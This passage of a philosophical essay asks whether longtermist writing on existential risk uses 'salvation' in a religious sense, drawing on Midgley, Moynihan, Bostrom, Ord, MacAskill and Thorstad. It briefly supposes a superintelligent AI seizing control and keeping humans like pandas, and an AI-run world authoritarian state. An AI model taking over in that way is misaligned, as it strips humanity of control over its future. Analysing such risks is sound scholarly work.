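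People who look for hidden religion will probably find some, as an example in Jones's *Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (2022) shows. When President George W. Bush announced air strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars linked this to the Book of Revelation, in which the kings of the earth hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones points out that the Taliban really did hide in caves. He would call secular thought apocalyptic only where the writer explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic ideas and their appeal. The political theorist Judith Shklar was stricter still about the related word "millennial", arguing in 1965 that it did not apply to communism because communists never promised eternal salvation. Longtermists don't promise it either, unless they add the transhumanist hope of defeating death, because even a civilisation that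 lasted a billion years would consist of people who died.

Jones's rule may be a little too strict, since people do absorb ideas without knowing where they came from. But it rightly puts the burden of proof on the critic. Anyone who says that a longtermist is preaching salvation should be able to point to something in the text that can't be explained as talk of ordinary rescue.

### Midgley on salvation through science

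The English moral philosopher Mary Midgley made a version of the critics' case decades before anyone used the word "longtermism". She gave the Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh in 1990 and published them in 1992.

In *Science As Salvation*, Midgley (1992) calls the hope that science can save us "by no means nonsense", though badly confused. It made good sense in the seventeenth century, because the founders of modern science believed that God had made nature, that studying nature was one way of celebrating his glory, and that this celebration was the soul's proper destiny. They could say what awaited people and why science helped them reach it. A modern scientist who keeps the hope but drops God has to explain both in another way.

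Midgley thought that some scientists had answered with daydreams. Science officially only establishes facts, but she found scientists writing about immortality, mastery of the universe, humans without bodies and intelligent self-reproducing computers, which one would expect only in science fiction. *Pork Pie in the Sky*, a review of her book, says that her theme is the "last chapters" of scientists' books, in which they loosen their grip on reason and turn to myth. She devotes a chapter to one of her main targets, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed adapting human beings for outdoor life on Mars. She thought Dyson should first explain how to get round the known objections, as a biologist who proposed to engineer angels or winged pigs would have to.

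Midgley objected to missing arguments as well as religious overtones. This is clearest in her article *Evolution as a Religion*, which discusses prophecies of a future superhuman, or "Omega Man". She says that scientists sometimes treat these predictions as an established part of the theory of evolution, although they depend on picturing evolution as an endless escalator. That picture is incompatible with Darwin's approach, and the prophets don't argue for it separately. She concludes that the predictions have "no standing at all".

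Midgley was criticising promises about human destiny, so her argument doesn't apply to a longtermist's estimate of the risk from pandemics, even if the estimate is wrong. It does apply to descriptions of what humanity will gain by surviving. Torres reports Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵⁸ conscious beings could one day live in computer simulations, which resembles the promises on Midgley's list. Bostrom can fairly reply that he is calculating how many such beings there could be, not predicting that they will exist. But anyone who uses the number to set priorities today still has to argue that the simulations are reasonably likely, that the beings in them would be conscious, and that their existence would be good. Longtermists can leave the simulations out, though, because Greaves and MacAskill's multiplication works just as well even if none of the future people are simulated.

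The Gifford Lectures website's summary of the book says that Midgley thought the era of looking to science for salvation was ending. The summary itself is less hopeful, and suggests that society has simply moved its need for salvation from science to technology without asking where the need comes from.

Stefani Ruper, a scholar of religion, tried to answer that question in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Salvation through Science Alone* (2020). The thesis builds on Midgley's work but uses "salvation" in a third sense, to mean relief from existential anxiety, or distress about death, loss and the other limits of human life. In this sense, friendship, dancing or a walk in the woods can save someone. Ruper had panic attacks about dying almost daily from the age of four, until Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* and popular science books brought some comfort. One of the thesis's case studies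 is the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who found relief from the thought of death in the biology of multicellular organisms.

Working on existential risk might save some people in Ruper's sense. One effective altruist has worried online that stories of an AI apocalypse attract people from strict religious backgrounds because a stark choice between salvation and destruction relieves them of uncertainty. That seems plausible for some of them, but reading about a one in six chance of catastrophe must make others more anxious. And because Ruper deliberately separates salvation from religion, a belief wouldn't be religious just because it calms someone down.

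### Moynihan's chapter on physical salvation

Moynihan is a sympathiser who chose the word himself, so he passes a relaxed version of Jones's test. He titled the last chapter of *X-Risk* (2020) *Physical Salvation*, followed by the word "Vocation". It opens with Anton Wilhelm Amo, a philosopher born in what is now Ghana. The Dutch West India Company took Amo to Europe when he was a small child, and a German duke received him as a "gift". By Moynihan's account, he became the first African to attend a European university and later lectured at Halle and Jena. In 1738 Amo wrote that all human learning has two ends, self-preservation and perfection, for people "collectively and singly".

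Moynihan takes from Amo a distinction between surviving and flourishing. He writes that survival is "sufficient" for flourishing, but he must mean "necessary", because he immediately adds that survival alone is no measure of it. The word "physical" keeps his title close to the plain sense of salvation, since the danger is to bodies and not to souls. Amo's second end, flourishing, brings it closer to the religious sense, since people would survive in order to perfect themselves. But Amo writes that this perfection can "take on all possible increase", which sounds more like steady improvement than like arriving in heaven.

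Later in the chapter, Moynihan goes much further and suggests that art in the far future could make restitution for all the opportunities lost through past deaths and extinctions. Intelligence would then have "justified its existence" by "reversing and recompensing" the sufferings that led up to it, and reason would have escaped "the iniquity of extinction". Formulalessness' *Book Review* (2021), a religious blogger's long commentary on *X-Risk*, reproduces the passage from page 416 of the book.

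People who build flood defences don't describe their work this way. Preventing the next extinction does nothing for the creatures that died in earlier ones, so Moynihan must also want the future to put the past right. "Iniquity" is a moral word, and a strange one for an asteroid strike, since nobody was to blame for the extinction of the dinosaurs.

Yet the book's final page is much closer to the plain sense. Moynihan says there that we have a duty to survive "in order to find out where we might be taking ourselves". The duty holds even if the world seems to be getting worse, because the world could still become "astronomically better" as long as ethical beings are around. He doesn't promise that it will or claim to know where history is heading. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper 2021) quotes a line from the book that says the human being has a vocation "to liberate itself from its own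 extinction". This use falls somewhere in between, because extinction is something that can be prevented, but "liberate" implies that people are already captives.

Torres claims that Moynihan wrote "approvingly" of a "secularised doctrine of salvation", but quotes only those four words, which Moynihan might have used to describe somebody else's view. Moynihan's publisher also denies, in its description of his book *X-Risk*, that the idea of existential risk is a secular reprise of religious prophecy. But that denial concerns the idea of the danger, and a person can hold a modern idea of extinction along with a very old hope about what escaping it would achieve. Moynihan appears to endorse that hope in his own voice on page 416, so Torres is probably right about his sympathies, although the four quoted words don't prove it.

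### Who uses the word

Moynihan's language does not seem typical. The passages Torres quotes from leading philosophers to set out the longtermist view don't contain the noun "salvation". Bostrom writes of "vastly improved survival prospects", Greaves and MacAskill of "a million lives saved", and Ord of a "vast and glorious" potential. Torres was looking for signs of religion and would have had good reason to quote these writers on salvation, so the word's absence is evidence that it isn't central to how they describe their view. The evidence is weak, because a critic's selection of quotations can't replace a search of their books. In the dispute, the noun comes mainly from critics, including Torres, Becker and Midgley.

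Ćirković, the co-editor of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, for example, defends the study of existential risk without using the word "salvation". *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) is a scathing review of Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Ćirković says Becker's main thesis is that people who study existential dangers are themselves dangerous. He replies with what he calls a "trivial insight", that no future, bright or grim, is possible without successful management of existential risks. Becker's preferred future, like Elon Musk's, requires people to survive.

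The claim that humanity can have a future only if someone manages existential risk is nearly right. Humanity does have to avoid extinction, but it can do that without anyone managing the risk, as it did by luck through some 300,000 years of asteroids and supervolcanoes. The claim also holds only for extinction, since people who survived another kind of existential catastrophe would have a future, though perhaps a grim one. Still, it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only Silicon Valley billionaires want to prevent extinction.

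### Replacing "salvation" with "survival"

Readers can tell which sense a writer is using by replacing "salvation" with "survival" and checking which of the four parts (the threat, what awaits people, the rescuer and the finality) is lost. If none is, the writer meant rescue in the plain sense.

Nikolai Fyodorov was a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and Christian thinker who influenced Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He wanted humanity to use technology to achieve universal salvation. The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism* explains that this meant reviving our ancestors, becoming immortal, making human nature divine and finally regulating the cosmos. The Philosophical Salon's *Universal Resurrection* describes his "common task" as recovering every life ever lived. "Universal survival" would clearly be the wrong paraphrase, because most of the people Fyodorov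 wanted to save were already dead.

| Passage | Parts that "survival" loses | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fyodorov's universal salvation | Threat, what awaits people, finality | The dead, their return, and immortality |
| Moynihan on recompensing past suffering | Threat, what awaits people, finality | The wrong done to the dead and its full repair |
| Moynihan's chapter title | What awaits people | Amo's second end, perfection |
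| Moynihan on the duty to continue | None | Only a hope that things may improve |
| Torres's "doctrine of salvation" | What awaits people, rescuer | Utopia, and the machine that brings it |
| Midgley on salvation through science | Threat, what awaits people | Meaninglessness, and a purpose to replace it |
| The choice between salvation and destruction | None | Mainly the comfort of a simple choice |
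| Ćirković on managing risks | None | Nothing, since he doesn't use the word |

Moynihan's passage about recompense loses the same parts as Fyodorov's project, which is striking because Moynihan is a modern historian of science and Fyodorov was a Christian mystic. Fyodorov's project is more extravagant, though, because he wanted to bring the actual ancestors back to life, while Moynihan imagines art that makes up for lost lives.

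In the row for Torres, the rescuer is the friendly superintelligence. Torres quotes Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that such a machine would "eliminate or reduce" many of the risks that humans create, as well as nearly all the natural ones. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, has said that if people get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable". Torres jokes about a god arriving by machine, but Bostrom and Tallinn are describing a tool that would make disasters less likely, as vaccines do. A rescuer in the religious sense comes of its own accord, out of mercy or justice. The comparison fits better when people expect the machine to decide for them what a good life is, but neither man says that in these quotations.

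### Rescue and the future it protects

In this test, the replacement for "salvation" has to be a bare word like "survival", or defenders can bias the result without noticing. Suppose a longtermist uses "prevention of existential catastrophe" instead and reports that no meaning is lost. Losing humanity's potential already counts as such a catastrophe, so the new phrase still includes part of the religious-sounding content, the great future that awaits people, and the substitution can't reveal it.

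If people lived for the next million years in peace, health and freedom, with roughly today's technology, but never got any further, they would not need saving in the plain sense. By Bostrom's definition, they may well still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if they had permanently lost the chance of something far better. The critics' case is strongest here, because whoever calls that life a catastrophe is measuring it against a higher condition that humanity ought to reach. The reply that "salvation" is meant in the plain sense can't explain why falling short of that condition is a disaster.

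Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, make the same point without mentioning religion. In *Democratising Risk* they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates their field. It defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, which ties the definition to utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They propose separating the study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of such events. All researchers in the field could then give the plain-sense reply. They would say what might kill everyone and how to stop it, and leave the debate about humanity's purpose to others.

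Longtermists have a reasonable answer to part of this. Mentioning a future worth having doesn't by itself turn a rescue into salvation in the religious sense, because people carry out ordinary rescues partly for the sake of the future too. A surgeon who saves a five-year-old cares about the eighty years the child may have ahead of her, and most of us think her death would be worse than that of a man of ninety-five partly because she would lose so much more. Nobody calls the surgeon religious for this. Similarly, someone can say that extinction would be terrible because of everything it would prevent, without promising that the future will be wonderful if we survive.

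The answer works as long as it leaves open what humanity does with its future. The surgeon doesn't count the operation as a failure if the child grows up to run a shop happily instead of becoming a concert pianist. A longtermist who wants to keep people alive and free to choose their own way is in the surgeon's position. One who has decided that humanity must settle the galaxy or leave its biology behind is more like the pushy parent, and means more than "survival" by "saving humanity". Whether longtermists who appeal to humanity's potential must take the second position is a separate question, about purpose in history.

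The difference also affects how much people can be expected to do. Preventing a particular disaster is a task that can be finished, whereas a duty to make up for every past death has no obvious limit. Formulalessness saw this problem in Moynihan's passage about art, complaining that "I would have to make art whether I wanted to or not". The blogger also wondered how strictly anyone would enforce such a duty. Formulalessness objects to giving up freedom for the sake of art and games, but not to the religious sense of salvation as such, and prefers a theistic account of why humanity should survive.

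The plain sense can still be harmful. Harper's review of *X-Risk* is mostly about the British eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who worried a great deal about human extinction. Harper thinks Moynihan treats them too gently. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that eugenics was "going to save the world". Charles John Bond, a doctor who gave the Galton Lecture in 1928, spoke instead of "race survival", compared the poor to "parasitic cancer cells", and recommended that his audience welcome "the extinction of the degenerate race".

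## Whether "humanity's potential" gives history a purpose

When a teacher tells a girl that she has the potential to be a doctor, he may mean only that she could become one, or he may mean that she ought to. Critics suspect that writers on existential risk use "humanity's potential" in the second sense, to mean that humanity ought to become something in particular. This matters because Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, so humanity can suffer one without dying out. If "potential" refers to a goal that history is supposed to reach, the field's central definition is teleological.

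### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means producing nearly as much, and controlling nature nearly as well, as any civilisation feasibly could. Humanity might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or stop advancing. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity but with terrible flaws that nobody can fix. For example, intelligent machines might replace us and run an advanced civilisation without any of them being conscious. The fourth is later ruin, in which humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then destroys them.

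MacAskill and Assadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A superintelligent AI might take over and create an almost worthless future while conserving human beings much as we conserve giant pandas. Extinction isn't sufficient, presumably because worthy successors might carry on after us.

Technological maturity is an odd thing to find in a definition of catastrophe. Bostrom values technology only as a means, since he counts a flawed realisation as a disaster even though it has excellent technology. A civilisation with nearly every feasible ability could do nearly anything worth doing, so one that never gets those abilities misses most of what it might have had. But that follows only if the best things in life need advanced technology, or if it matters a great deal how many people get to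 enjoy them. Almost every moral view treats the death of everyone as terrible, but far fewer treat a failure to maximise control over nature as a comparable disaster.

Ord leaves technology out of his definition and calls an existential catastrophe simply "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

### Destiny and option

Torres thinks longtermists treat humanity's potential as a destiny. In an essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres traces the idea to an analogy between humanity and a single person. When the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey died in 1930 at 26, people who knew his work mourned what he would have gone on to do. On Torres's reading, longtermists believe that humanity also has a potential, beyond that of each individual, and that nothing matters more than fulfilling it.

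Defenders can reply that "potential" has more than one sense. An acorn has the potential to become an oak, and it will grow into one unless something stops it. Aristotle thought that becoming an oak was the acorn's purpose. When an estate agent says that a house has potential, he means that a buyer could improve it, for example by converting the loft. The house has no natural purpose that goes unfulfilled if the buyer leaves the loft as it is. Longtermists can use "potential" in the estate agent's sense. They compare the futures that people could bring about and judge that some would be much better than others. That judgment requires a standard of value but doesn't assume that nature has a goal.

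This reply answers the charge that longtermists must believe history has a built-in goal. Bostrom says in his 2013 paper that we may not yet know what humanity's ultimate aims should be, and he recommends preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is valuable. He would have little reason to recommend this if he thought humanity's destiny was already known.

Ord's writing gives Torres's argument more support. In *The Precipice* he sketches a three-stage strategy for humanity: becoming safe from existential risk, reflecting at length on what would be best, and finally achieving our potential. The word "achieving" suggests that our potential is a goal and not just an option. A longtermist who adopts this goal may give humanity a purpose without finding one in history, much as a homeowner who feels obliged to convert the loft has taken on a project. Having a purpose is not religious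 in itself, since the doctors who eradicated smallpox had one too. It becomes more troubling if the longtermist thinks that people who would rather not take part are bringing about a catastrophe.

### Three possible futures

Suppose humanity has one of three futures. In the first, everyone dies in 2100. In the second, humanity reaches a plateau and never advances beyond today's technology, with a steady population of ten billion contented people for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. In the third, humanity flourishes and spreads to other stars, with a steady population of a trillion for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, the plateau contains 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁴ lives, and the spreading civilisation contains 10¹² × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁹. These figures are only illustrative, and they are small compared with those in the literature.

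| Future | Lives still to come | Humanity saved, in the plain sense? | Bostrom's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in 2100 | Roughly 10¹⁰ | No | Extinction |
| The plateau | 10¹⁴ | Yes | Permanent stagnation |
| A flourishing civilisation that spreads | 10¹⁹ | Yes | No catastrophe, if it matures and avoids later ruin |

The reply that saving humanity only means averting a catastrophe works for extinction but not for the plateau, because Bostrom's classification counts the plateau's million years of contentment as a catastrophe too. If the value of a future is simply the sum of the good lives in it, the plateau has a hundred-thousandth of the value of the spreading civilisation, so it is about 99.999% as bad as extinction.

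That result depends on adding up value without limit. MacAskill and Assadi also discuss views on which value has an upper limit. They write the value of an outcome as *f*(total wellbeing), where *f* always rises with wellbeing but gets ever closer to that limit. If the limit is low enough, the plateau might already be nearly as good as anything could be, and a longtermist who held this view could leave its people as they are.

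This is closer to what most people think. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, where wars have ended, nature has been restored and science is still advancing. By their own common-sense intuitions, we shouldn't give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good that future would be. The plateau is worse than this utopia because its science has stopped, but many people would refuse to gamble with it for the same reason.

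Someone who adds up value without limit and cares only about the expected total would accept a similar gamble. A commenter on Scott Alexander's forum post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) says that a total utilitarian longtermist would prefer a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a glorious future among the stars to the certainty of five billion years on Earth. With the figures above, a 1% chance of the spreading civilisation is worth 10¹⁷ lives, a thousand times as many as the plateau contains. The commenter thinks Torres is "basically right" that longtermism can push people towards ideas without guard rails. It doesn't push everyone that way, because its three premises don't require accepting the gamble, but a longtermist who wants to refuse it needs some further principle.

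The reason the people on the plateau never advance also matters. They may be unable to, because they have used up some vital resource or a permanent tyranny forbids research. Or they may be able to start at any time but prefer not to. By Ord's definition, they have lost much of their potential only in the first case. Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation seems to cover both cases, because they never reach technological maturity in either.

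A total utilitarian would regret both cases equally, for the sake of all the people who never get to live. That regret is a moral judgement and doesn't imply that history was heading anywhere. But for the people on the plateau, the judgement would work much like a destiny, giving them an enormous task that they hadn't chosen and could never give up. Torres is wrong to find a destiny in every use of "potential", but "destiny" does fit the view of anyone who thinks a free and contented people has failed by staying as it is.

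### Preventing extinction without a grand future

Most of the case for preventing extinction does not depend on humanity settling the galaxy. Greaves and MacAskill's multiplication used a future population of 10¹⁴, the same as the plateau's, so its result would stand even if the plateau were the best future we could hope for. People can still object to the argument on other grounds.

A much shorter future is enough for many purposes. A commenter on *longtermism seems like a religion* counted 400 billion people in another thousand years of ordinary life, assuming 40 generations of ten billion people, each lasting 25 years. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 4 billion lives.

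The sum overestimates the number of future lives because it replaces a steady population of ten billion every 25 years, and people live much longer than that. If they live to 80, a thousand years contains about 125 billion lives, and one percentage point is worth 1.25 billion. The sum is also right only if the reduction is permanent, and as the commenter recognises, each generation may have to reduce the risk again. But even if we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives, nearly the population of Germany.

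Alexander thinks that philosophers who are motivated by the far future should say so, but that with everyone else it is better to talk about existential risk. A listener under 50 doesn't need a theory about the moral status of people in the year 30,000 to worry about something that might kill "you and everyone you know". Talking about existential risk also moves the argument to whether the danger is real, which Alexander thinks is the question people should be debating.

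Alexander believes that longtermism rarely leads to different practical conclusions from careful thinking about the next hundred years. To show how it could, he asks readers to choose between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive now. A longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war, because of all the generations that would never exist. Alexander admits he had to rig the example, since nobody can offer to end the poverty of a billion people with certainty.

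He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through the best global health charities. He thinks $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. If he is right, reducing existential risk is a good cause even for people who care only about the present. But his view of what the money could achieve is a guess, and he concedes that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities.

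Other commenters found cases where the two outlooks differ. One pandemic might kill 99% of humanity and another might kill everybody. If only people alive today count, the second is about 1% worse. A longtermist thinks it is vastly worse, and so has far more reason to pay for shelters in which a few thousand people could survive and start again. The outlooks also differ when the risk is small. Someone who thinks extinction this century is very unlikely may still prioritize preventing it for the sake of the far future, but has much less reason to do so for the sake of people alive now.

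MacAskill replied to Alexander that people should promote the goals they believe in, because the means to those goals can change. He worried about recruits who cared about AI but not about future generations. They might hear that safe AI could bring them "a digital immortality of bliss", decide that this was worth a gamble, and join the people who want to build AI as fast as possible. In this example, the hope that most resembles religious salvation belongs to people who aren't longtermists, and concern for future generations is supposed to restrain it.

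### Wright and the direction of evolution

Critics looking for a writer who does see a direction in history would do better to look at Robert Wright. In *The God Test*, published in June 2026, Wright treats AI as the latest stage in a three-billion-year development. According to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, he argues that evolutionary dynamics like those that produced intelligent life are now driving the advance of AI. In a review for UnHerd, Scialabba (2026) explains that Wright borrows the idea of a "noosphere", a growing web of organisation and thought, from the Catholic scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Wright believes this web has now become a rudimentary planetary brain "whose neurons are human brains". In *Adopt AI or Die?*, a review for The New Republic, Jacob Bacharach writes that Wright sees advanced AI as an evolutionary outcome, "possibly even a terminal one".

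Wright doesn't seem to think a good outcome is inevitable. According to Scialabba, he discusses utopia and apocalypse dispassionately and wants national and international regulation. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) reports that he fears a worldwide authoritarian state, run by people or by AI, but is cautiously optimistic that people can avoid it by understanding each other better and resisting tribalism. The book's title suggests that humanity faces a test it can fail. The publisher also promises that AI could give our species "a unifying sense of purpose", but people would acquire that purpose by working together, and it needn't have been a purpose of evolution.

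Even a reliable tendency in evolution wouldn't be a purpose, just as a river has no purpose in flowing to the sea. Longtermists don't need such a tendency. Greaves and MacAskill's premises could all be true even if evolution had no direction and intelligent life were a fluke. If longtermists believed that history was sure to reach its goal, they would have no reason to protect the future. They see their work as urgent because they think an accident could end intelligent life and nothing in nature would prevent it.

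Bostrom comes closest to describing a direction of history in a remark that MacAskill and Assadi quote. He mentions the thought that many sufficiently good future civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. Just as an object that comes close enough to a planet will fall towards it, a society that became wise and decent enough would go on improving until it was nearly perfect.

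The remark helps support Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. If nearly every future will be either almost worthless or almost ideal, it makes sense to concentrate on avoiding the worthless ones and leave the rest to the survivors.

MacAskill and Assadi are less confident in the survivors. They imagine an immortal dictator taking over the world, so that society's future depends on what he wants. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or he might deliberately avoid finding out. Even well-meaning people could be wrong about what is good and use the resources of the cosmos to build endless temples to their god. So the idea that history tends towards the best outcome does appear in longtermist writing, but as a tentative conjecture about civilisations that are already in good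 shape, and other longtermists have argued against it.

### Futures without a final state

Some writers who take existential risk seriously reject the idea of a final state. Moynihan wants a world that is "survivable rather than solved", resilient enough to last and free enough for people to disagree. He thinks history will go on as long as there are beings who reason, even after they have built machines cleverer than themselves, because reasoning means correcting oneself. He also thinks a value that nobody could revise or reject would not be worth much.

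Moynihan is also suspicious of the wish to fill the universe with minds. Religious thinkers once believed that God had already filled it with life, because a full cosmos was better than an empty one. After scientists looked for other minds and found none, he says, people kept the ideal but began to treat it as a goal instead of a fact. He still thinks we need the idea of a perfect answer as a guide, even though he doesn't expect anyone to reach it, because without it we would have no reason to give up our mistaken opinions.

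*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) introduces an interview in which Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, complains that AI is supposed either to bring heaven on earth or to kill us all, with nothing in between, "which seems kind of silly to me". Kelly calls himself a "protopian". He expects the world to get better slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step, and says that paradise would bore him. He is also a religious man who had an epiphany in Jerusalem one Easter morning, so religious belief does not always come with a taste for final states.

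Middling outcomes get too little attention, but even if one is likely, an unlikely disaster could still happen. Slow improvement also requires people to be alive to make it. Kelly rejects the idea that history has an end point, but he still believes it has a direction. In an earlier profile, Gilman called him "an unapologetic techno-determinist" who thinks that the structure of information networks will inevitably shape society.

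MacAskill's recent work is harder to classify. He is now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes between making sure that humanity survives and making good futures even better, and argues that the second deserves more attention. With Assadi, he divides the value of an action accordingly:

ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

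P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first term measures the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second measures the gain from making the future better if we avoid one.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future would then have 10% of the value of the best possible one. Removing the risk completely gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, the same as leaving the risk alone and raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% (0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02). The online *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* quotes MacAskill making this comparison. It also reports what he considers the strongest argument against his approach, that we know much less about how to make the future better than about how to survive.

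MacAskill and Assadi use a hypothetical world government to show how Maxipok can go wrong. The government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise have a value of 1, creating the government would add 0.01 and subtract 0.05, but it would still be the right choice under Maxipok.

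The arithmetic is sensible, but it makes "saving humanity", in its plain sense, an even less adequate description of what longtermists want. A future with 10% of the best possible value might contain no disaster that anyone living in it would notice, yet some longtermists would call it a catastrophe. One commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* argued that most changes with predictable effects on the very long run would leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as we could otherwise have had, and should therefore count as existential catastrophes. If "catastrophe" covers every permanent loss of that size, averting catastrophe is almost the same as reaching for a near-perfect future.

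MacAskill answers the fear of utopianism with "viatopia", which he explains in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026). The word means roughly "by way of this place", and he uses it for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still see the point of a good education. Similarly, he suggests, we can aim for a society with plenty of wealth, little risk of catastrophe, a habit of moral reflection and many futures still open to it. He says utopians have a bad record because their ideal societies tend to appal later generations, and he expects any utopia we designed now to do the same. He also thinks Kelly's approach of solving the most urgent problem at each step is inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives no way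 to choose between them.

This is far from a doctrine about the end of history, and MacAskill does not describe a paradise, but he still defines viatopia by comparison with a near-ideal future. In a footnote, he says it is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify. The plateau, with no risk of extinction for a million years, would fall far short if value simply adds up, though it might qualify if value has a low ceiling.

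One reader of the essay proposed dropping that requirement. The reader wanted viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that always treats its answer to how we should live as provisional, even after billions of years, and never settles into an ending that merely seems grand and excellent to it. By that standard, the contented people of the plateau would have done nothing wrong, as long as they could still change their minds.

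## A dangerous period, lasting safety and very large stakes

If humanity faced Ord's one in six chance of catastrophe in every century, it would have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years and one chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. Longtermists who expect a future of millions of years therefore usually accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level, a state Ord calls "existential security". This part of longtermism most resembles a salvation story, because the people who survive a terrible danger reach permanent safety.

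The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, thought it might happen on many worlds. In his account, intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and soon learn how to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do, and survive, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. Sagan describes no chosen people and no rescuer, and he doesn't promise that we will survive.

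### How much depends on the danger ending

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) works out what happens to the case for longtermism without this hypothesis. Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

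v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With r at one in six, that comes to 5v, so the whole future is worth only five centuries.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v. Halving the risk is worth 0.5v whether the risk is one in six or one in a million. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the future they would be protecting, and the two effects cancel out.

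A gain of 0.5v, or half a century of human life, is still large. If ten billion people live in each century, it is worth five billion lives. But nobody knows how to halve the risk, and most projects would reduce it by very little. A project that cut it by a trillionth would gain a trillionth of v, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survives this century, the later ones have an expected value of 9,999v, and adding this century's v makes survival worth 10,000v. Halving the present risk raises the chance of survival from 10 in 12 to 11 in 12, so it gains a twelfth of 10,000v, or about 833v. That is nearly 1,700 times as much as before.

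Thorstad also gives a formula for a dangerous period of N centuries:

gain = f·v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·S

Here S is the value of a future that starts after the danger has ended. Applied to halving a risk of one in six, the formula gives these results:

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
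| 1 in 100 | 8.3v | 2.0v | 0.5v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83v | 17v | 0.5v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 833v | 162v | 0.6v |

So the danger has to end soon, and the safety that follows has to be very good. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. If surviving means a long and happy life, the person at risk this weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but the person at risk all year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

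Longtermists could object that later centuries will probably be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. Thorstad allows for this. Halving a one in six risk gains 3v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 33v if it grows with the square of time, and about 543v if it grows with the cube, even if the danger never ends. Value might grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. This is an exception to the claim that astronomical value requires a time of perils. But the settlers would have to set off soon, while still facing a one in six chance of extinction every century, and Thorstad points out that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

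### Reasons to expect safety

Ord estimates the existential risk per century from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000. People lived with roughly that much danger for about 2,000 centuries, until they invented nuclear weapons, so existential security at that level would return humanity to a condition it has known before. This makes security sound less like heaven, but reaching it would still be hard, because people would have to eliminate nearly all the risk they create themselves while still knowing how to create it.

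Thorstad thinks the usual argument for present danger is also a reason to doubt future safety. Pessimists say the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by their reasoning the risk should rise. To expect lasting safety, they need some reason to think people will soon learn to control that technology.

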